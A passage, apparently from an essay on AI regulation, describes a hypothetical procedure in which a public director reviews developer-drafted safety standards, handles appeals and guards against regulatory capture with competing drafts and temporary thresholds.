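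One developer appeals, arguing that the experiment was too small. The panel rejects this because chance alone would produce a gap as large as 25 against 10 in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. The safety group also appeals, because the standard covers only released models and the director never explained why. The panel agrees and tells the director to decide again whether the standard should cover models that companies use internally.

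The developers contributed the test and most of the wording, but a public official chose the number that determined the public's risk. None of the steps gave the developers any authority. If university researchers had written the same draft, the standard would have been just as legitimate.

The procedure could still become one of Edelman's symbolic structures. A director who depended on the developers might approve 60% and copy their reasons, and the paperwork would look the same as if the director had judged independently. A single decision would not reveal this, but a long record might. If the director had approved twenty company drafts without a significant change, legislators should suspect that the review was a formality. They could then have public experts write a competing draft of the next standard, so that the director had to choose between the two and explain why.

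The process could also be too slow. If it took nine months, developers might release several new models before it ended. On the first day, the director could adopt the developers' proposed threshold of 60% as a temporary minimum with a fixed expiry date. The developers could hardly call it unworkable, since they proposed it, and the public would have some protection while the experts checked whether 60% was low enough.
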